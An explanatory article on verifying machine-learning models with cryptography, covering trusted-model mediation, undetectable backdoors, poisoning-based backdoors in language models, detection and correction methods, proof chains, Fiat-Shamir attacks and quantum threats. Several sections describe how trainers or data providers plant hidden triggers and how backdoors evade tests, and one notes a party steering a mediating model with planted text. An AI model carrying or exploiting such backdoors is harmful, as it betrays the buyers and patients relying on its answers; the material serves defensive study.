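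In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a machine learning model as the mediator. The two sides agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a short list of permitted outputs, such as the numbers from 1 to 10. The model reads both sets of files inside an isolated system, returns one of the permitted outputs, and keeps none of the data. This requires a model that is good enough at the task, a system that releases only the permitted output, and a way for both sides to check which model and prompt are in use.

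The limit on outputs protects privacy even if the model misbehaves. An output that can only be one of ten numbers carries at most 3.3 bits of information, far too little to reproduce a patient's file. Repeated runs can reveal more. In Shumailov and colleagues' simplest example, two people learn which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. If one of them could repeat the comparison with different figures, 32 runs would be enough to find the other's 32-bit number. Multiparty computation has the same weakness, so the parties have to limit the number of runs with either method.

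Correctness is a bigger problem. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees rest on experience with the model rather than mathematical proof, and that a full proof may be impossible because a request in ordinary language doesn't define one exact answer. The hospital also has an interest in the result, so it could add a sentence to its notes that pushes the model towards a 10, and the company could not detect this without reading the notes. An open-weight model lets both sides check what is running, but also lets the hospital test misleading notes on its own copy until it finds some that work.

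The parties must also trust whoever runs the machine. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host or trusted hardware, but note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors have no built-in way to guarantee that a model retains nothing between runs, so operators would need measures such as switching the machine off and on. They accept that this replaces one trusted party with another, but argue that it is easier to trust a fixed model with restricted outputs than a person who could repeat what they have read. For small, well-defined calculations, such as the hospitals' total of rare tumours, they expect ordinary cryptography may remain the better choice.

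## Hidden backdoors that a proof of training does not exclude

Keeping scans and weights secret does not protect against a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen trigger. Either the trainer or a data provider can plant one. Suppose a bank buys a loan model from a company. The model predicts defaults well, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank could test the model on thousands of new applications without finding the backdoor, because almost no genuine application contains the digits that trigger it.

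Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find.

If the tester can only send queries, the theorem applies to every classifier. If the tester also has the weights and the training data, it applies only to two simple kinds of network, random Fourier feature networks and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second case requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. An earlier extension to language models relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method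 of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use.

The theorem also limits robustness certificates. In the simple networks above, a small change to any input can flip the backdoored model's answer, yet no efficient test can distinguish that model from an honest one. A sound certifier such as PANDA could not certify the backdoored model against changes of that size. It would therefore fail to certify the honest model almost as often, since otherwise its results would distinguish the two models.

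### What a proof of training rules out

A proof of training shows that the company followed the agreed procedure, but it may not exclude a backdoor. In the cases where the tester sees the weights, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If the company could choose its own seed, its proof would be valid for a backdoored model.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the customer supplies the random numbers, the company proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. The joint seed from *Proving how a model was trained* serves the same purpose. If the bank also trusts the data, the recipe and the starting weights, the company has no choices left, and anyone who followed the recipe would have got the same model.

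Few purchases meet all these conditions. The data may come from the company or from strangers, and a proof of training is just as valid for poisoned data.

A bank usually hires a company to train a model because it doesn't know how to do so itself, so the company writes the training program that the proof will cover. The bank may be unable to tell whether an unusual step in that program improves accuracy or allows a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder than one where the bank only rents computing power, and they leave it as an open problem.

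Starting weights matter because most proofs for language models cover only fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of their backdoors survive further training by gradient descent. A company could therefore fine-tune a backdoored model on clean data, prove every step, and still have a working backdoor.

Even a fully honest training run leaves weaknesses in the model. Researchers have found that many kinds of classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs that the classifier puts in the wrong category after a tiny change. A company that knows the weights can search for such changes and sell them, even if it never planted a backdoor.

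### Backdoors that arrive through the data

A data provider has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than a trainer does. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker uses 5,000 labelled examples to teach a language model a secret rule about which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender with 5,000 examples of the same kind, each correctly marked as a trigger or not, can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

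Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than guessing.

The defender needs the weights and a good supply of labelled triggers. In practice the triggers come from deliberate attack exercises or from investigations after an incident, so a bank might have none until somebody has used the backdoor. The theorem also does not cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, or who design the training inputs around a secret key. It applies to a hospital that only mislabels scans, but not to the company that trains the model.

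Some detectors work well without such a supply. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes UNMASK, a detector for language models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across 40 poisoned settings, covering two attacks and four models, it detected 99.3% of cases on average with a 5% false-alarm rate. Further training with the discovered trigger then reduced the attacks' average success rate from 95% to 1%. These figures apply to the tested attacks and don't guarantee anything against a backdoor designed to evade UNMASK.

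### Correcting a suspect model's answers

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user can defend against a backdoor without checking whether the model has one. The user calculates each answer from the model's answers to other, random questions. This technique, called random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s.

Suppose the correct credit score is 10 + 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two figures in an application. The bank doesn't know this formula, only that the score is roughly linear. An applicant with the figures (4, 2) should score 24, but a backdoor makes the model output 90.

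1. The bank picks a random line through (4, 2) and two points on it, say (5, 4) and (7, 8).
2. It asks the model to score these points and gets 32 and 48.
3. The second point is three times as far from the applicant as the first. The score rises by 16 over two steps, or 8 per step, so one step back from 32 gives 24.
4. The bank repeats this with other lines and takes the median.

The bank picks the points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted region. If the model is badly wrong on 1% of that region, each line has at most a 2% chance of including a bad answer, whichever applicant the company wanted to favour. With eleven lines, the chance that six or more are bad is less than one in 30 million.

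A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, queries the model only near the original input. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, their notes on an MIT course, give the radius within which no change can alter the result as

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If *p* is 97.7%, the radius is about 2σ. But a company can corrupt the model throughout the neighbourhood of one application, and the most common answer is then the company's. Random self-reduction avoids this because its questions come from the whole region.

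#### What the method assumes

For the linear version, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that:

- the true labels are close to a linear function of the inputs;
- the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region without dents or holes;
- the attacker may choose the model and the input to attack, but not the population or its true labels;
- the model is accurate on most inputs, which the user can check on a small random sample.

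The correction itself uses no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't depend on how many figures an application contains. Learning a linear rule from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to the number of figures.

The correction also magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 33 instead of 32 in the example, the result would have been 25.5, an error of 1.5. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its edge, so the random points tend to be far from the applicant and close to each other. For *n* figures, the theorem guarantees a corrected score within δ only if the model is within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 100 figures and a tolerance of one point, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 points. A second method reduces the growth in error from about *n* to about *n*⁰·⁹ and prevents the company from pushing an applicant's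 average score up or down. It requires some labelled data, and the true labels must contain noise that no attacker controls.

The same approach works for polynomials of degree *d*, using *d* + 1 points on each line. The error can grow by a factor on the order of (*nd*²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for *n* = 100 figures and *d* = 2.

For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, the user can build a whole clean model. The user queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their importance from trusted data. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to the same list of combinations, so the company's choice of model has almost no influence on the clean model, and the company cannot choose which applicants it might get wrong.

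Few models that people buy today meet these assumptions. For a tumour detector, the evenly spread inputs would be images of random pixels, and no simple formula connects the diagnosis on such an image with the diagnosis on a real scan. Alam and Saalmann say it is an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way, and the method cannot protect chatbots until someone finds such a structure.

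### Checking the answer instead of the model

For some tasks a customer can ignore the model's history, because a simple program can check each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to supply the evidence that such a program needs. Their definition starts with a fixed verifier *V*, written by people for one task. For every question, *V* must reject a wrong answer except with a small probability *s*, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. A model is then β-self-proving if, for questions *x* drawn from a stated distribution,

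P(*V* accepts the model's answer to *x*) ≥ β.

Such a model answers at least a fraction β − *s* of those questions correctly. More importantly for a suspicious customer, the protection against wrong answers applies to each question separately and to every model, even a backdoored one. A backdoor could still make the model fail to prove its answer to a chosen question, but the customer would notice.

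Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, with −1 and 3 as its proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model had output 3, no proof would work, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6.

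They used two main training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of answers with accepted proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The second method needs no example proofs, but it works only if the model can already produce an accepted proof sometimes, so it is usually used after transcript learning. A variant of transcript learning also shows the model intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate these proofs.

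| Training of a model with 6.3 million weights | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The test used 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Even the best model gave correct answers without a valid proof 2.6% of the time, and a careful customer would have to discard those answers. Training with verifier feedback took four million iterations in one run, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning with intermediate steps.

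Developers now train large language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, including in fields such as medical reasoning and robotics. Amit and colleagues describe this technique as an implementation of their second method, but it does not necessarily provide the same guarantee. If the reward program compares answers with a list of known solutions, it cannot check the answer to a customer's new question. A model that writes proofs in Lean does fit the definition, because the customer can run the checker on each proof.

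Each task needs its own verifier and, in these experiments, its own model. No program can confirm a tumour diagnosis from the scan and a short proof, so clinics still have to judge the model as a whole.

### Checking a model with less data than learning takes

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who asks $1 million for a model that is 80% accurate on test data. The buyer can confirm the 80% with a modest random sample. Finding out whether 80% is good is harder, since a better model might reach 95%, or the task might be so noisy that no model could do better.

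A proof of training doesn't settle this. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, propose proving the quality of the result instead. For a class of possible models *H*, the seller must convince the buyer that its model *h* satisfies

error(*h*) ≤ lowest error of any model in *H* + ε.

An honest seller should succeed with high probability, and a dishonest one should almost never get a worse model accepted. Models are compared by their average error over the population, so a model that passes can still have a backdoor that affects only rare inputs. The check protects buyers against models that perform poorly overall, for example because the seller used skewed data.

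The seller has to show that every other model in the class also makes mistakes. Suppose the class consists of rules of the form "malignant if wider than *t* millimetres", and that 10% of all cases are malignant growths narrower than 6 mm and another 10% are benign growths wider than 8 mm. A rule with *t* below 6 gets all the large benign growths wrong, and any other rule gets all the small malignant ones wrong, so every rule has an error rate of at least 10%. The seller names the two groups, and the buyer estimates their sizes from a small sample. If the seller's rule has an error rate of 12%, it is within two percentage points of the best possible.

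Goldwasser and colleagues prove three main results:

- For rules that combine *d* thresholds of this kind, the buyer needs about √*d* examples, while learning takes about *d*. With 10,000 thresholds, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and the effect of ε. In the original version, the seller's error may be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε.
- For Fourier-sparse functions, a broad class that includes decision trees, a buyer with only random examples can check a seller who can ask for the label of any input it chooses. The buyer mixes in questions whose answers it already knows, to catch a lying seller. The result assumes evenly distributed inputs.
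- For some other classes, checking takes about as many examples as learning, so the seller's help saves almost nothing.

Later work removed the factor of two for thresholds. Shafer also reports that for any class with VC dimension *d*, a measure of its complexity, the buyer needs at least on the order of √*d*/ε² examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for more classes of Boolean functions, and other researchers have covered quantum learning and equilibria in games. None of the extensions Shafer lists is for deep neural networks, so a buyer of a tumour detector cannot yet use this method to learn how much better a rival's model might be.

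## Linking the proofs into one chain, and how the chain can fail

A clinic that buys the tumour detector wants to know that each answer came from a tested model, trained as agreed on genuine scans. The proofs described so far each cover part of that claim, but a company could assemble valid proofs about unrelated datasets and models. Balan and colleagues therefore treat machine learning as a pipeline and ask what would connect its parts. They divide it into six stages:

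1. Raw data: the scans are authentic.
2. Preparation: the company selected and converted them in the stated way.
3. Training: the agreed algorithm, run on the prepared data, produced the model.
4. Evaluation: the model meets its requirements.
5. Inference: this model gave this answer.
6. Unlearning: the company removed a record from the model on request.

They advise giving each stage its own proof, with neighbouring stages sharing a commitment, rather than using one proof for everything. Each proof takes in the commitment from the stage before, shows that the hidden data match it and that the stage ran correctly, and outputs a commitment to the result. A single proof would have to be reworked for each type of model and data, and it would prove the training again for every answer. The proof systems that suit training also don't always suit inference.

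Suppose the proof of training ends with a commitment that begins a91f. A proof of inference for that same commitment continues the chain. A proof for a commitment that begins 7c02 may also be valid, but it concerns another model, and the clinic's software can detect the mismatch by comparing the two commitments.

### From a signed scan to a prediction

In the hospital example, let C₁ be the commitment to the hospitals' archive, C₂ to the prepared training set and C₃ to the weights.

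| Stage | Statement | Who proves it | Who checks it | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Every scan in C₁ has a valid signature from a registered scanner | Hospitals | Company, auditor | The scanners' keys, the doctors' diagnoses |
| Preparation | Applying the published filter and conversion to C₁ gives C₂ | Company | Auditor | The choice of filter |
| Training | Running the agreed program on C₂ with the joint seed gives C₃ | Company | Auditor | The recipe and the starting weights |
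| Evaluation | The model in C₃ passes on scans drawn after C₃ was public | Company | Auditor, clinics | The auditor's sampling and labels |
| Inference | The model in C₃ gives this answer on this scan | Host | Clinic | That the clinic's patients resemble those in the test |
| Unlearning | C₂′ lacks the patient's scan, and training on C₂′ gives C₃′ | Company | Patient, auditor | That no altered copy of the scan remains |

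The auditor can check the first four rows once and list C₁, C₂ and C₃ in the certificate, so the clinic only has to check one proof of inference per answer.

After unlearning, part of the chain has to be redone. The certificate covers only C₃, so the auditor has to test the model in C₃′ before clinics can rely on it. The patient also has to watch later updates in case the company puts the scan back. Balan and colleagues consider this monitoring impractical for most people and suggest that regulators do it for them.

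### The gaps between the stages

When Balan and colleagues published their framework in June 2025, they knew of no system that covered the whole pipeline, and they found data preparation especially weak. Suppose the hospitals sign 100,000 scans and the company trains on 94,000 of them. It may have removed blurred images, or it may have removed every scan from a hospital it didn't want to pay. It could also have changed some labels. The proof of training would be valid in each case because it starts from C₂.

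Proving the selection can take a lot of computation. Developers often filter data with another AI model, so each decision to keep or drop a scan needs its own proof of inference. Franzese and colleagues' estimate for an image classifier implies about nine minutes per image. At that rate, proving 100,000 decisions would take one machine 1.7 years.

Many images arrive compressed, so the proof has to cover decompressing them. The host must also convert the clinic's scan exactly as the company converted the training scans. If the company divided brightness values by 4,095 and the host divides them by 65,535, the model receives an image sixteen times too dark, but a proof of inference that starts after the conversion would still verify.

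Researchers have covered parts of this stage. Balan and colleagues cite ezDPS, which proves that two standard methods of condensing data were carried out correctly, and another system that does the same for table operations such as filtering and sorting. Neither system's proofs extend to training.

The other main gap lies between training and inference. Training and inference proofs often use different proof systems, which round numbers differently. If one system stores a weight as 0.4237 and the other as 0.42, an honest company produces two commitments that don't match. It must then also prove that the second model is the first one rounded by a published rule. ZkAudit avoids this by using compatible proofs for both stages, though only for image classifiers and recommender systems.

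#### What later work has closed

Progress since then has been uneven. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) surveyed the field and found that most research was on inference, with much less on preparation and training. A later paper, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), still described inference as by far the most explored area.

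Two systems strengthen the link to the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that VFT, the fine-tuning system that folds its proofs into one certificate, commits to the data's sources, licences and preparation as well as the data itself. This fixes which preparation the company claims to have carried out, but showing that it did so requires a further proof or trusted hardware, which VFT offers as an option. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model to a dataset from an approved source without proving every training step. This saves computation, but a company could still depart from the agreed recipe.

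Commercial use lags further behind. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it looked at sold proofs of inference. FlashProve, which appeared two months later, covers only one of the six stages.

### Linking proofs without leaking the weights

The most useful advance is in the links, which show that the weights inside a proof match the commitment the auditor signed. The latest version of *Artemis* tests several ways of doing this on models of up to 81 million weights. Recomputing a SHA-256 hash inside the proof made proving 18 to 27 times slower for the two smallest models and ran out of memory for the rest. Poseidon, a hash designed for proofs, made proving roughly 3 to 19 times slower. Artemis's own method added at most 14% to proving time.

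Artemis makes the link by comparing two polynomials at a random point, and revealing their value there would leak information about the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, 2 and 5, which serve as the coefficients. The polynomial is then 2 + 5β, which equals 37 at β = 7 and 17 at β = 3. A customer who saw both values could solve for both weights. For a larger model, the customer would need about as many values as there are weights.

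To prevent this, the prover commits to a random mask μ before it learns the random numbers α and β. It then reveals only

μ + α(2 + 5β).

With μ = 50, α = 3 and β = 7, this is 161, or 60 modulo 101. For every possible value of the polynomial, some mask gives 60, so the customer learns nothing. Without the multiplier α, the company could run different weights and commit to a false mask that cancels the difference.

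Artemis found that several systems lack this protection. VerITAS, the photo-editing system, reveals values of the committed image with each proof. FlashProve has the same leak and addresses it by renewing its commitment. The danger is greater in Icefish, where a biobank commits once to human genetic data and reuses the commitment in many studies. Over enough studies, the leaked values could reveal the whole dataset.

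### Signed records instead of proofs

If producing a proof for every stage is impractical, a company can keep signed records instead. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes such a system, built at Intel Labs.

1. Software hashes everything that enters or leaves a stage, such as a dataset or a set of weights.
2. The stage runs inside trusted hardware.
3. The hardware signs a record of the hashes and of the software that ran. The record includes the hash of the previous stage's record, which joins them into a chain.
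4. A public log stores the records in a Merkle tree to which its operator can only add.

Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in tests that fine-tuned small language models, while a proof of fine-tuning takes roughly a thousand times as long as the training step it covers. Atlas also handles preparation like any other stage, which no proof system yet does. But the clinic has to trust the hardware and the operator of the log. Spoczynski and colleagues do not cover physical attacks, and researchers have since used such attacks to break the type of Intel protection that Atlas uses. They also note that support for attesting graphics processors was still limited.

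*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) adapts Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software, to sign models. A publisher proves that it controls an online account, receives a short-lived certificate, signs the model, and records the signature in a public log. Everyone who downloads that version can check that they have the same file, and the publisher can search the log for signatures it didn't make.

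This would help against attackers who upload harmful models under other people's names. Researchers have found 1,681 leaked access tokens that could have been used to do this on Hugging Face, a large library of models. But fewer than 2% of the models there used the library's own signing feature. Sigstore may make signing more popular because publishers don't have to look after long-lived keys.

A signature shows who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. The company could sign a statement that it trained on 94,000 scans when it had trained on only 60,000. The signature is still useful because a clinic that later discovers the lie can show a court what the company claimed. Atlas adds hardware attestation of the software that ran. A company could reasonably use hardware records for preparation and training, where proofs need the most computation, and zero-knowledge proofs for evaluation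 and inference.

### How errors add up

The chance that a chain fails is at most the sum of the chances that its stages fail, even if the failures are related. Suppose five proofs can each be false with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the auditor's test has 99% confidence. The bound is then 1% plus a negligible amount. If the company replaces its proof of training with a sampled check that misses cheating 5% of the time, the bound rises to 6%, and strengthening the other proofs would not noticeably reduce it.

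If a stage has no check, the company can make it fail at will, and the end-to-end claim then has no support. If nobody checks preparation, the clinic can still know from valid evaluation and inference proofs that its answers come from the model the auditor tested, but not that the model was trained on the hospitals' scans.

### Missing equations

These probabilities hold only if the equations in a proof correctly describe the model. Designers call the equations constraints and the full set a circuit. If a constraint is missing, a cheating prover can succeed every time, however large the field. Attackers have used missing constraints to forge transactions in other deployed proof systems, and a forged proof looks no different from an honest one.

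Circuits for machine learning contain many range checks, and designers want to remove the unnecessary ones because proving time grows with the number of constraints. This is risky. Suppose a model gives whole-number percentages *b* for "benign" and *m* for "malignant", and the circuit requires that

- *b* + *m* = 100
- *b* is between 0 and 100
- *m* is between 0 and 100.

Either range check is redundant, because the other range check and the sum check together imply it. A designer who notices this for each check separately might remove both. The circuit would then accept an output of −20% benign and 120% malignant.

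*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that avoids this mistake. The tool computes the possible range of every value in the circuit and records which constraints establish each range. It then goes through the checks one at a time, removing a check only if the remaining constraints still establish the same facts. It rejects circular arguments, such as using each percentage's range to justify the other's.

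The team tested it on circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints from two widely used tools, ezkl and zkml. It removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and 48.7% at most, while earlier optimisers removed no more than 0.4%. Proving time fell by a third on average and by 72.8% in the best case.

The tool guarantees that the smaller circuit accepts nothing the original would have rejected, but not that the original was correct, so a constraint the designer forgot stays missing. Finding such errors requires comparing the circuit with a definition of the model, which is the purpose of machine-checked proofs such as FlashProve's.

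### When a hash replaces the verifier's coin tosses

Even if the circuit is perfect, the proof depends on challenges that the prover can't predict. Most proofs that come as a file derive these challenges from a hash, a technique called the Fiat-Shamir method.

One kind of failure occurs when a careless programmer leaves part of the public statement out of the hash, which has to cover the whole statement as well as the prover's messages. In the earlier matrix example, leaving out the product lets the host learn the random vector first and then choose a wrong product that passes the test. In *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024) examined such errors in real software. Programmers can fix them by adding the missing values to the hash.

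Another weakness is harder to fix because it affects correct software. Security arguments for Fiat-Shamir usually treat the hash as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns a truly random output for each new input. A real hash is a short program, so another program can contain a copy of it. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, used this to attack a standard protocol based on GKR, the layered method behind many proofs for neural networks. They built a program that computes the upcoming challenge and prepares values to match, which lets the prover get a false output accepted. They also showed how to rewrite any program so that it behaves the same on every input but allows a false proof. Earlier failures of this kind involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

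Experts disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to real attacks, because the programs involved are still highly contrived. He accepts that it rules out a general proof that the method is secure. Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) expresses more concern about the idealised models themselves, which can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in reality.

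The risk for a tumour detector depends on who writes the program. A plain network has no reason to calculate a hash, so an auditor who reads its definition should notice if it does. A training program written by the company deserves more suspicion. However, the auditor cannot ban hashes, because recursive proofs of training contain a verifier that has to calculate them. A live verifier who picks truly random challenges avoids the problem, but then the proof convinces only the person who took part.

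### Elliptic curves, hashes and quantum computers

Most of the remaining risk is that the mathematical problems cryptographers assume to be hard may not be. Many commitments depend on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find *x* from *g* and *gˣ* in a suitable number system. Practical schemes use points on an elliptic curve, but small numbers are enough to show the idea.

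A Pedersen commitment to a message *m* with random number *r* could be

com = 2ᵐ × 9ʳ modulo 23.

For *m* = 3 and *r* = 4, com is 2. Anyone who discovers that 9 is 2⁵ modulo 23 can raise *m* by 5 and lower *r* by 1 without changing the result, so the same commitment also opens to *m* = 8 with *r* = 3. In a real scheme, there is no known practical way for an ordinary computer to find the corresponding exponent. A large quantum computer could find it with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994.

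| Component | Example of its use | What it rests on | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA signatures | Identity certificates | Factoring large numbers | Anyone who has one can forge signatures |
| ECDSA signatures | Identity certificates | Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | Anyone who has one can forge signatures |
| Pedersen commitments | Outside commitments in Artemis | Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | One commitment opens to several models |
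| KZG commitments | *Seal, Then Sample* | Elliptic curves, secret starting parameters | One commitment opens to several models |
| Merkle trees | Data archives, public logs | Hash functions | No practical attack known |
| Hash-based proofs | FlashProve | Hash functions | No practical attack known |

Quantum computers speed up searches against hash functions, but finding an input with a given 256-bit hash would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Poseidon deserves less confidence than SHA-256 because it is much newer and cryptographers have spent less time trying to break it.

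A chain that mixes these components is only as secure as the weakest one. If an auditor signs certificates with ECDSA, an attacker who can break ECDSA can forge a certificate for a bad model and attach valid hash-based proofs to it. Artemis can work with a hash-based proof system, but its tests still used a Pedersen commitment as the outside commitment to the data.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

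Some of these components may fail before anyone builds a large quantum computer. In the statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update to the affected schemes can remove them. They said the weaknesses had always existed and were unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices. The post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rest on different mathematical principles. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, starting with the most critical. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

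Official descriptions of the danger differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US notices from 2 December. The National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat in their joint notice. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is near.

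The affected algorithms remain unnamed, and the advice to adopt post-quantum standards covers only part of the chain. Hospitals can use NIST's encryption and signature standards for sending data and for scanner signatures, but NIST has no equivalent standard for zero-knowledge proofs or for commitments to a model's weights. A cautious company can choose a hash-based proof system, but it must evaluate the particular design itself.

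### Old certificates after a break

If somebody breaks the commitment scheme behind the tumour detector's certificate, the auditor's signature may still be genuine, but the commitment it covers opens to more than one model, just as the toy commitment opened to both 3 and 8. The company could then serve a model that costs less to run and prove that it matches the certificate.

The break would not necessarily expose the weights. A Pedersen commitment fits every possible message equally well, so even someone with unlimited computing power learns nothing from it. Encrypted scans are more vulnerable, because an intruder who had recorded them in transit could read them once the encryption failed, even if the scheme had since been changed.

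Proofs that a clinic checked before the break remain good evidence about past diagnoses if the clinic can show when it checked them. It could do this by recording each proof's hash in a public log at the time. But the December weaknesses make the date of a break hard to establish, because they have always existed and someone may have found them earlier without disclosing them.

The company can prepare by moving its certificate to a new scheme while the old one still holds.

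1. It makes a second, hash-based commitment to the same weights.
2. It shows the auditor that both commitments contain the same model.
3. The auditor signs the new commitment with a post-quantum signature.

The second step is the hard one, because proving the match in zero knowledge could take too much memory for a large model, as Artemis's SHA-256 tests suggest. The company could instead have an approved program check the match inside trusted hardware. A company issuing its first certificate can avoid the problem by publishing both commitments from the start and using both in the audit. Once the old scheme has failed, a match with the old commitment proves nothing, so the auditor has to test the model again on fresh scans.
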